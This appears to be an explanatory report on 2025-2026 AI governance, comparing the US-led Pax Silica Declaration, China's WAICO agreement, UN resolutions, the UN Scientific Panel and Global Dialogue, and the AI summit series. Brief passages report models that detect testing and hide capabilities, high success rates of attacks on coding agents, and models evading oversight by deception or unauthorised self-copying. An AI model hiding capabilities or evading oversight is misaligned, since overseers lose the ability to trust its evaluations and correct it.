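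Members sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a short text that sets up no council, secretariat, dues or votes. They agree to deepen their economic partnership and encourage joint work along the whole AI supply chain, from energy and minerals through chips and networks to "frontier foundation models", the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They also pledge to reduce excessive dependencies, act against overcapacity and dumping, and cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from undue access or control. The text does not name China, but these pledges address standard American complaints about Chinese industrial policy. In return, signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the Declaration as non-binding from the start.

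The first seven signatories of Pax Silica were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Seven more joined over the next six months, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Ten more signed at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: the EU and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and El Salvador), and Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues put the total at 24 after the summit, and ITIF put it at 25 by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, which may explain part of the difference.

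The EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration even though it has the kind of AI law that Kratsios criticizes. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes signing as a way to make chip supplies more secure, create openings for European business and support Europe's technological sovereignty. The Declaration takes no position on AI regulation, so the EU could sign without changing its AI Act.

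### What the June summit added

The summit also produced a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which the United States and 34 other governments signed. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) counts 35 "countries and regions" and says that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, chaired the discussions.

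The statement's signatories support rules that advance innovation and investment, and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in all their economies. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and will look into jointly exporting "our AI stack", meaning the chips, networks, models and applications that make up a working AI system. They also want more private investment in data centers and in open and closed models. Washington was therefore using a supply-chain meeting to gather support for its view of how states should regulate AI, days before the UN met in Geneva on the same subject.

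| | WAICO agreement | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | China | United States | United States |
| Signatories | 38 by November 2026 | About 25 by August 2026 | 35 in June 2026 |
| Legal force | Binding on members once in force | Non-binding | Statement of shared aims |
| Decisions | Council, by two-thirds if consensus fails | No joint procedure | No joint procedure |
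| Funding | Annual dues and outside contributions | None in the text; separate US grants | None in the text |
| Main subject | Development, capacity-building and standards | Supply chains and economic security | Light regulation, investment and exports |

Neither American text covers any of the four tasks of safety coordination. Both often use the words "secure" and "trusted", but mainly to describe suppliers and networks.

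### The money

The State Department has little public money for Pax Silica. Its Pax Fund reuses money that Congress had set aside for international technology security under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor production. According to Tanner and colleagues, the department invited bids on 1 July 2026 for three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. By comparison, Kratsios said in New Delhi that America's four largest AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Bean mentions a request to Congress for $50 billion, but that is a thousand times the maximum for one of these agreements and may be a slip for $50 million.

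The first project is a digital system that certifies where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, so that customs officers can clear them faster. It will begin in Panama's ports and connect to the tracking systems that customs offices, port operators and shippers already use. If the pilot works, a second phase will extend it to other countries. For that phase, Bean lists India, some Latin American economies and Indonesia, which has not joined Pax Silica but did sign the WAICO agreement. He points out that the same data could help enforce export controls on chips. A port that adopts the system to clear goods faster might also help Washington track restricted chips.

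Larger sums would have to come from investors. Bean describes a proposed fund involving SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates, as well as a training project with Stanford University and plans for an AI industrial park in the Philippines. He found few tangible results and no clear public-private partnerships, and urged the administration to announce some by Pax Silica's first anniversary in December 2026. Tanner and colleagues summarize a discussion in which several experts also asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap.

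Critics say the initiative is unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Bean accepts that it started slowly but still considers it the best-placed group for the purpose. Members sign a common declaration and then make separate agreements with Washington, which lets the United States ask each one for what it does best, such as refining minerals or packaging chips. A small member therefore negotiates alone with the world's largest AI power, while in WAICO it would at least have a vote.

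### The offer to developing countries

Exports are the other half of the American approach. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists what Kratsios announced in New Delhi:

- The Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages of American technology that it helps to export.
- The Treasury will start a fund at the World Bank to help countries pay for AI, and several US lending agencies will open programs of their own.
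- A Tech Prosperity Corps within the Peace Corps, the US overseas volunteer service, will send people to help governments put AI to use in public services.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology will work on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The first three address much the same needs as China's capacity-building. Xi pledged 5,000 training places, while the White House summary gives no figures for volunteers or loans. The American offer does deal directly with financing, which Kratsios named along with a shortage of technical skill as the two extra barriers for developing countries. Loans could pay for the computing power missing from China's pledges, although borrowers would have to repay them and would be buying American equipment.

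### The administration's reasons

The administration's first argument is about sovereignty. Kratsios argues that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. Chinese officials also invoke sovereignty, but they use it to argue that each state should have an equal say in an international organization. Kratsios says a country is sovereign when it owns and uses the best available technology and keeps its data at home, and that no country can realistically build all of that technology itself. He told the summit that American companies would build the infrastructure for their partners, who would own it.

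The second reason is innovation. Kratsios worries that societies may abandon AI out of fear, as he thinks they did nuclear power. He also argues that policy focused on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out. Heavy rules do tend to burden small firms more than large ones. But four American companies became dominant without any global regulator, so regulation can't be the main thing holding back competitors in poorer countries. When Kratsios himself described their difficulties, he talked about money and skills.

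The administration also distrusts bodies that China could sway. It has some reason to, since a majority at the 2012 telecommunications conference in Dubai signed a treaty that the United States opposed. In AI, Washington can fall back on the network of safety institutes from the Biden years. Brookings reports that the United States still convenes this network through its own institute, now renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center also has agreements to test models from five leading American developers before release. Some of the most useful American safety work therefore continues at a technical level, with much less publicity than Pax Silica.

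### Does absence leave the chair to Beijing?

Critics answer that a country can't counter Chinese influence in meetings it skips or sends junior officials to. The United States would have no vote, for example, on any technical standards WAICO's Council adopted. Axios (2025) wrote after Kratsios's UN speech that if AI causes a disaster, the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to respond. The experts in the July discussion agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum.

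The criticism is fair about influence, but China does not take over every meeting the United States neglects. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Geneva dialogue, and India hosted the summit in New Delhi. El Salvador had signed the Pax Silica Declaration less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired in Geneva, so the United States had a partner as co-chair even though it sent a low-level delegation.

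About 90 countries and organizations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, while 35 endorsed the AI Opportunity statement, which is itself a declaration. Supporters of the administration's approach would therefore be wrong to argue that access to American technology draws more states than declarations do. They have a stronger argument about which states join. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands make most of the advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them, and all four are in or aligned with Pax Silica. None has joined WAICO. India and the United Arab Emirates, which China would have liked to have in WAICO, signed the American declaration but not the Chinese agreement.

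Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Neither convener made it choose between them, and it can seek both American investment and Chinese training.

### When the United States withholds the technology

The reply also assumes that partners can count on the technology, and in 2026 the US government gave them reason to doubt it. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Yet the government held up the release of Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. By the July discussion, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to advanced American models. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the briefing, had argued on 1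 July, days after the Washington summit, that the "embargo" on Anthropic's latest models damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

The hold did not keep Anthropic off the market permanently, and the company announced a later version, Fable 5.2, in November. But the hold showed signatories how little the Declaration protects them. Members commit only to "endeavor" to provide access, and the text includes no notice period, list of permitted reasons for a restriction, or way to appeal. A health ministry that had built a service around an American model could lose an expected upgrade because of a decision made in Washington without its input.

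A second restriction came in the week of Trump's APEC speech, when the United States moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers in several countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Chinese companies had been able to use chips in other countries that they could not import themselves, and experts told Castillo and Kurtenbach that the change closed a loophole worth billions of dollars. The rule has a clear security purpose, but it also limits the promise Kratsios made in New Delhi, because the owner of an American-built data center may no longer be free to choose its customers.

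These restrictions make Chinese open models more attractive, because nobody can recall a model once a user has downloaded it. Participants in the July discussion said several firms were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, or were combining the two. The United States can also offer open models, as Kratsios did in New Delhi, but they do not help a partner that wants a more capable closed one. To help such a partner, Washington would have to say in advance when it might withhold a model and for how long, which would limit its own freedom of action.

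## Can the United Nations bring both powers into one process?

At the UN, the United States and China have each supported the other's proposals on AI. They led separate General Assembly resolutions in 2024, and both passed without a vote. In 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue, again without a vote. But in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and still sent an official to the dialogue's first session in July.

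### The resolutions of 2024

American diplomats negotiated the first resolution over several months with more than 120 countries, including China, Russia and Cuba, according to *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is safe* (Lederer, 2024). The resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), encourages governments to identify, test for and reduce the risks of AI systems before deployment, using methods that work across borders. It also encourages ways for users and outside parties to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents, and calls on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

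China's resolution followed on 1 July. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) deals mainly with help for developing countries, such as training courses, joint laboratories and technology transfer. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role in the negotiations. In the same press appearance, he criticized a proposed US rule limiting American investment in Chinese AI and chips, saying such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States had therefore accepted a phrase that China could use against American restrictions.

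| | US-led resolution | China-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| States sponsoring the first draft | 55 | 28 |
| Sponsors at adoption | 124 | More than 140 |
| First sponsors that had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026 | 7 | 15 |
| Help for developing countries | Yes, in detail | Yes, as the main subject |
| Testing before deployment | Yes | No specific request |
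| Incident reporting | Yes | No |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The first sponsors of the two drafts were mostly different countries. The American list included Japan, Brazil, Kenya and most of Europe. The sponsors of China's draft, listed in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), were mainly African and Asian states, with no Western ones. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on both lists. More than half of the states on China's list later signed the WAICO agreement, so sponsoring its draft was an early sign of who would join.

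The division was much weaker by the time the Assembly adopted the two resolutions. One had 124 sponsors and the other had more than 140, so at least 70 of the UN's 193 members must have sponsored both. China sponsored both, and its own resolution reaffirmed the American one and repeated the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

The United States conceded little by supporting China's text, because the American resolution already made most of the same points about development. China conceded slightly more, since it sponsored wording on testing and incident reports that its own resolution left out. But neither text was binding or created a body to check whether anyone acted on it.

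### What the Assembly created in 2025

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that included setting up a scientific panel and a dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, which the UN General Assembly approved on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

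No state asked for a vote on the AI resolution, although the Trump administration had been in office for seven months and American diplomats were clearly willing to stand alone that day. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A month later, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

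The 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity. They produce an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can also issue shorter briefs. The report has to summarize and analyze existing research, so the Panel has no mandate to test AI models itself or demand data from developers.

The ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reported that the Secretary-General recommended the members after an open call that attracted more than 2,600 candidates. Under the resolution, he had to weigh expertise, geography, gender and countries' levels of technological development, and give due consideration to governments' nominations. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees could not apply. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China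 can each have at most 5% of the seats, although together they have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters.

The UN Global Dialogue is open to every member state, and companies, researchers and civil society also take part. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The president of the General Assembly appoints one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country for each session. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary, so delegates do not have to negotiate a declaration. This removes the pressure that produced the disputed votes in Dubai in 2012, but it also means that no government has to commit to anything.

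### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly appointed the Panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Another 72 member states did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the reasons governments offered.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or hold back technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

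Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Its representative regretted the vote and repeated the group's demand that developing countries have a fair part in shaping AI governance. China, speaking for itself, urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one member, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said this member managed a leading Russian state bank and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name and approve the other 39. The UN's account includes no reason for Tunisia's abstention.

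America's allies did not follow its lead. Australia, Israel and South Korea, all among the first seven members of Pax Silica, joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel. Britain, another of the seven, also spoke in support, though it urged the Panel's members to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

The charge of overreach is weak against the Panel, because a body that may not prescribe policy can hardly regulate anyone. It is stronger against the Dialogue, whose next co-chairs are supposed to seek agreement among governments on priorities for AI governance. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, answered the charge at the opening in Geneva. She pointed out that the UN Charter commits members to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems, according to the transcript in the United Nations'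 *Setting the Scene*. That wording easily covers a discussion of AI, but the Charter does not settle whether it is wise to hold the discussion at the UN.

### A report without recommendations

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, chair the Panel. Its members, working in seven groups on subjects from the science of AI to human rights, wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks and published it shortly before the Geneva session. The timeline in UN Geneva's *AI Governance* includes the Panel's warning of "catastrophic harm" from AI, with or without malicious people behind it. That warning is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's description of existential risk as an ideological fixation, though catastrophic harm is a broader category than extinction.

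Bengio told delegates in Geneva that no known technique can guarantee that AI systems will follow human instructions or laws. He added that some advanced models can detect when they are being tested and hide their capabilities, which makes test results harder to trust. Another member cited studies in which attacks on AI coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time. The working group on AI science found that safety checks still depend more on what developers choose to reveal than on outside audits.

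Ressa explained that the members had to agree on every finding, and that contested ones needed the most evidence. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Requiring agreement makes the report more useful to governments that distrust one another, since neither an American nor a Chinese official can easily dismiss a finding that experts from every region accepted. But if the report omits a danger, that does not mean the danger is small, because the members may have disagreed about it.

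The report makes no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues write that the co-chairs declined to make any because they thought it would politicize the Panel's work, but the Assembly had already left them little choice by requiring non-prescriptive reports. Members still gave their views on policy in speeches. Bengio told the delegates that policy was their job, but added that he thought the current path was "seriously dangerous" and that governments needed to wake up. Other members called for coordinated international standards and for rules covering both how developers design AI systems and the content those systems produce.

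Staying out of policy protects the Panel from objections by both the United States and China. If it told governments what to do, the United States would have a stronger case for its charge of overreach, and China could object as soon as a recommendation touched its domestic policy. The drawback is that nobody else has to take up the Panel's findings. The Dialogue receives the Panel's report each year, but its co-chairs only summarize what participants say about it, and no government has to explain why it has ignored a warning.

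The Panel's independence is also in dispute. Tanner and colleagues cite a Tech Policy Press article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others, *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*, published two days after the opening in Geneva. Ukraine's objection concerned ties to a government, but company ties could matter as much. Ressa told industry representatives in Geneva that some of their people sit on the Panel. These members may help the Panel understand systems that outsiders can't examine, but their presence also gives critics a reason to ask who influenced the findings.

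The resolution has some protections against this, including continuing disclosure of conflicts of interest and the limit of two members per employer. But it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures or set rules for when a member must stay out of a discussion. Publishing the disclosures and the working rules that Britain asked for would let outsiders judge for themselves, and the Panel could do much of this without a new resolution.

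### Two days in Geneva

Every member state could attend the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres spoke of 193 nations taking part, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* later reported delegations from 163 countries, so at least 30 members sent nobody.

Accounts of the number of people vary more widely. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* says the co-chairs' summary gives more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 from more than 170 countries. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil-society account from the Global Network Initiative, gives 2,200 from over 100 countries. Some of the difference may come from counting registrations, since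 a UN official said at the opening that more than 4,000 people had registered. The meeting was large by any of these counts. The best figure for countries is 163, because it comes from both the organizers and the co-chairs' final summary.

The best-documented speakers for the United States and China were Strickland, a White House adviser, and Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, rather than ministers. In remarks published by China's Foreign Ministry as *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), Jia called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and said countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". He also invited delegates to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Xi opened eleven days later. Guterres had attended the WAICO signing in Shanghai the day before the opening.

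China has voiced support for the UN throughout its work on WAICO. On 26 July 2025, the day Premier Li proposed WAICO, a vice foreign minister told the UN's technology envoy that China supported the UN as the main channel, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General* (2025). The two positions are compatible if WAICO carries out projects that the UN has endorsed, but they would conflict if China took standards or safety talks to WAICO first and brought the results to the UN afterwards. China has more to gain than the United States from praising the UN in public, because most UN members are developing countries and many of them share China's emphasis on capacity-building.

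In the consultation before the session, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups prioritized safety. Researchers and civil-society groups had reason to differ, since they see harms that wider access to AI could make worse. In more than 500 of the 1,500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July, so there was more agreement on holding further meetings than on what to discuss.

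The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives more detail on what developing countries wanted. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, called for a global fund for AI infrastructure, more technology transfer, and treatment of training data as a "sovereign resource" that countries control. The last demand could be hard to reconcile with the American resolution of 2024, which favored trusted data flows across borders. American companies need data from many countries, and their costs could rise if each government could decide who may use it.

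Guterres tried to combine the two agendas. He called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of measuring their risks. He also promised to send the General Assembly proposals for a Global Fund for AI, and said more than 20 states had nominated centers for a new capacity-building network. His most specific safety proposal was a pledge for companies to test AI systems for child safety before release, prevent the systems from producing sexual images of children, and connect children in distress with human help. Child protection may be easier to agree on than other safety issues, since the Trump administration also wants Congress to legislate on it.

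The co-chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided countries build capacity as well as gain access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Governments and companies should consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
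- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place for cooperation.

Capacity is prominent in the first two, which matches the governments' ranking. None of the four mentions testing advanced models, reporting incidents or setting limits on dangerous capabilities, although one of the session's four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The fourth refers to "interoperable approaches", which could include comparable tests but also almost any other joint work. The United States could probably accept most of this list apart from the role it gives to the UN, though more because the list is so general than because the United States supports the process.

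### AI for Good and its new commission

The ITU held its AI for Good summit in Geneva from 7 to 10 July, overlapping with the Dialogue. The summit is older and more technical than the Dialogue, and companies attend to show and discuss their products. The ITU had already held its own governance dialogue in July 2025, co-chaired by the United Arab Emirates and France, according to its *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). The statement reports more than ten thousand participants from around 170 countries, well above any figure for the 2026 UN session.

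Some of the work most relevant to safety took place at the summit. An ITU standards group ran a workshop on benchmarks, the common tests developers use to compare models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its evaluation initiative and invited organizations around the world to pool their testing methods and resources. The United States has stayed in the ITU, so its experts could take part in this work without the administration changing its position on global governance. They could help write the first drafts, which would otherwise be left to others, without committing to Chinese methods.

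The ITU also started the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of about 44 leaders, UN agency heads and company executives. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, and the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, launched it on 2 July, and it first met on 8 July. Its other members include the leaders of Singapore, Togo and Kazakhstan, countries that have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, the WAICO agreement, or both.

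Tanner and colleagues name seven other executives on the commission, from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Qualcomm and the Canadian developer Cohere. American companies have therefore sent more senior people to a UN-backed commission than their government sent to the UN Global Dialogue. The list includes no Chinese executives, but it is only partial.

Companies hold the test results and decide when to release models, a problem that the commission could address but neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can solve. A few executives could agree to share findings or report incidents without waiting for a treaty. So far, though, the commission has given priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That is a sensible goal for a telecommunications agency, but the commission's members have not promised to open their models to outside testing. Bringing executives and presidents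 together can also give companies influence over the rules meant to govern them. Chatham House had this risk in mind when it called for safeguards at meetings held alongside the ITU's summits.

### What limits the process

The UN can adopt a text by consensus or by majority vote. Consensus brought both powers into the 2024 resolutions, but it also lets either of them weaken or block a text. The majority can instead go ahead by vote, as it did in February, but the Assembly's resolutions do not oblige a dissenting state to act.

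The Panel and the Dialogue also cover only civilian AI. In his Geneva speech, Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons, but governments negotiate on those elsewhere. Excluding military AI made both bodies easier to set up. It also leaves a gap, because a hospital and an army can use the same model, and a state could refuse to discuss a dangerous capability by citing its military uses.

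Money is another constraint. The 2025 resolution required the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue from existing resources. It also invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, and the UN must make those contributions public. A donor could pay for delegates from poor countries to attend, which would widen participation but might also win the donor goodwill.

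The UN also does not yet coordinate its own work on AI well. UN agencies told the Dialogue that they had found 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Training was scarce compared with tools and research products, although it is one of developing countries' most frequent requests. The agencies have opened an online hub where governments can look for courses and fellowships, which should at least make existing ones easier to find.

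In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, one speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than write new frameworks. Chatham House describes a similar plan from Geneva, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link regional groups, technical bodies and smaller coalitions. These could agree on shared terms or methods and let others adopt them later. Chatham House expects the plan to work best among countries outside the US-China rivalry and says it cannot bind either power. The plan would still be worthwhile, because if 100 governments used a common reporting format, American and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to use it too.

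Guterres, who has promoted the Panel and the Dialogue more than anyone else at the UN, finishes his term on 31 December 2026. Chatham House notes that his successor could give the Dialogue less attention but cannot abolish it, because the General Assembly created it. The United States and China can each veto a candidate in the Security Council, so the next Secretary-General will need to be acceptable to both. That requirement could produce a useful intermediary or someone who avoids the subject.

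### The next session

On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs of the next Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. South Korea was a founding member of Pax Silica, and neither country is among the 37 named signatories of the WAICO agreement. El Salvador had also signed the Pax Silica Declaration before it co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva, so the United States will have a partner among the co-chairs for a second year. China has had no comparable partner among them, although it has supported the Dialogue more than the United States has.

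The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat for Geneva, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies will take over for New York. The New York session will run alongside a UN forum on science and development instead of AI for Good, so it may attract fewer company engineers and more diplomats.

Unlike their predecessors, the New York co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly will conduct that review during its session starting in September 2027 and may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The 2025 resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but schedules only the meetings in Geneva and New York, so participants in the July discussion counted only one more meeting.

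The same participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in the autumn of 2026 unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific. They suggested a joint response to incidents involving open models, or reports on AI's risks to the financial system. Both ideas are narrower than the priorities the co-chairs listed in July and would produce something other countries could use.

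The consultations can also draw on existing language. The 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which American diplomats negotiated and China sponsored, covers testing before deployment and incident reporting. The Trump administration may not want to revive a text from the Biden years, but it would struggle to argue that wording the United States proposed to the Assembly lies outside the UN's competence.

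## What happened as the AI summits moved from host to host?

The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 take place outside the UN. The series has no treaty, standing secretariat or fixed membership, so each host has largely made its own plans. Governments have also held three summits on military AI, in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña in Spain. The United States and China both endorsed the main text at two of the four general summits and one of the three military ones.

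### Bletchley Park and the invitation to China

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit's purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

China's invitation caused an argument within the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw it because Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak argued in a speech the week before the summit that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

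China attended the UK's AI Safety Summit and joined its declaration. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including Britain, and the European Union. It warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The participants agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and planned national policies that would include evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing.

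On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China backed a separate statement on bringing governments and developers together, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It names ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no Chinese developers. Leaving China and its developers out probably made it easier for the others to talk about unreleased models.

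### Seoul's detailed promises

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, China Daily reported.

The Seoul summit produced three texts, which appear together in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley also backed the leaders' declaration and its annex on safety science. Another 17 countries joined them in the ministers' statement. The United States supported all three texts and China supported none.

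These are the most detailed safety texts of the series. Between them they touch on all four tasks of safety coordination:

- **Shared evidence:** Leaders planned to use joint scientific assessments and to share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks.
- **Comparable testing:** They would exchange or jointly create evaluations and make their technical methods more compatible.
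- **Notice of incidents:** They mentioned monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, though they did not promise to warn one another.
- **Agreed limits:** Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards.

Ministers also said that a model might pose a severe risk if it helped non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

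Much of the language was conditional. Governments would share information "as appropriate", and their next steps "may include" joint evaluations. But the leaders also wanted an international network for safety science, and such a network did meet for the first time six months later, in San Francisco. The ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris.

### Paris changes the subject

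France held its AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. One goal was to attract interest and investment in French AI. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion over the next few years.

The Paris summit's statement deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and the public interest (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It praises the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and notes the voluntary commitments from those summits. But it doesn't mention thresholds, so the proposals that ministers had hoped to prepare for the summit never reached the main text.

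China endorsed the statement from France's summit, but two French allies, the United States and Britain, refused. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation and risk-taking, as DW (2025) reported. A British government spokesperson said the statement "didn’t provide enough practical clarity on global governance", according to CSIS.

China had good reasons to sign the statement. It supports capacity-building for developing countries and the UN's plans for a dialogue and a scientific panel. It also lists the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as one of the next milestones for carrying out the summit's commitments. Premier Li proposed WAICO at that conference, five months after the summit.

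### New Delhi and its growing list

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South. It opened the event to the public, and Brookings puts attendance at 300,000. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over two years (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India also joined Pax Silica during the summit.

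The Indian government announced that leading AI companies had voluntarily committed to publish anonymized findings about how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. Better testing has some safety value, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. Neither commitment deals with dangerous capabilities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome.

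Others welcomed the change of subject. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, liked the summit's emphasis on welfare and happiness. She told Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, that no credible Western AI summit would have used the tagline "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Countries without frontier developers can also contribute more to a summit about benefits than to one about testing frontier models.

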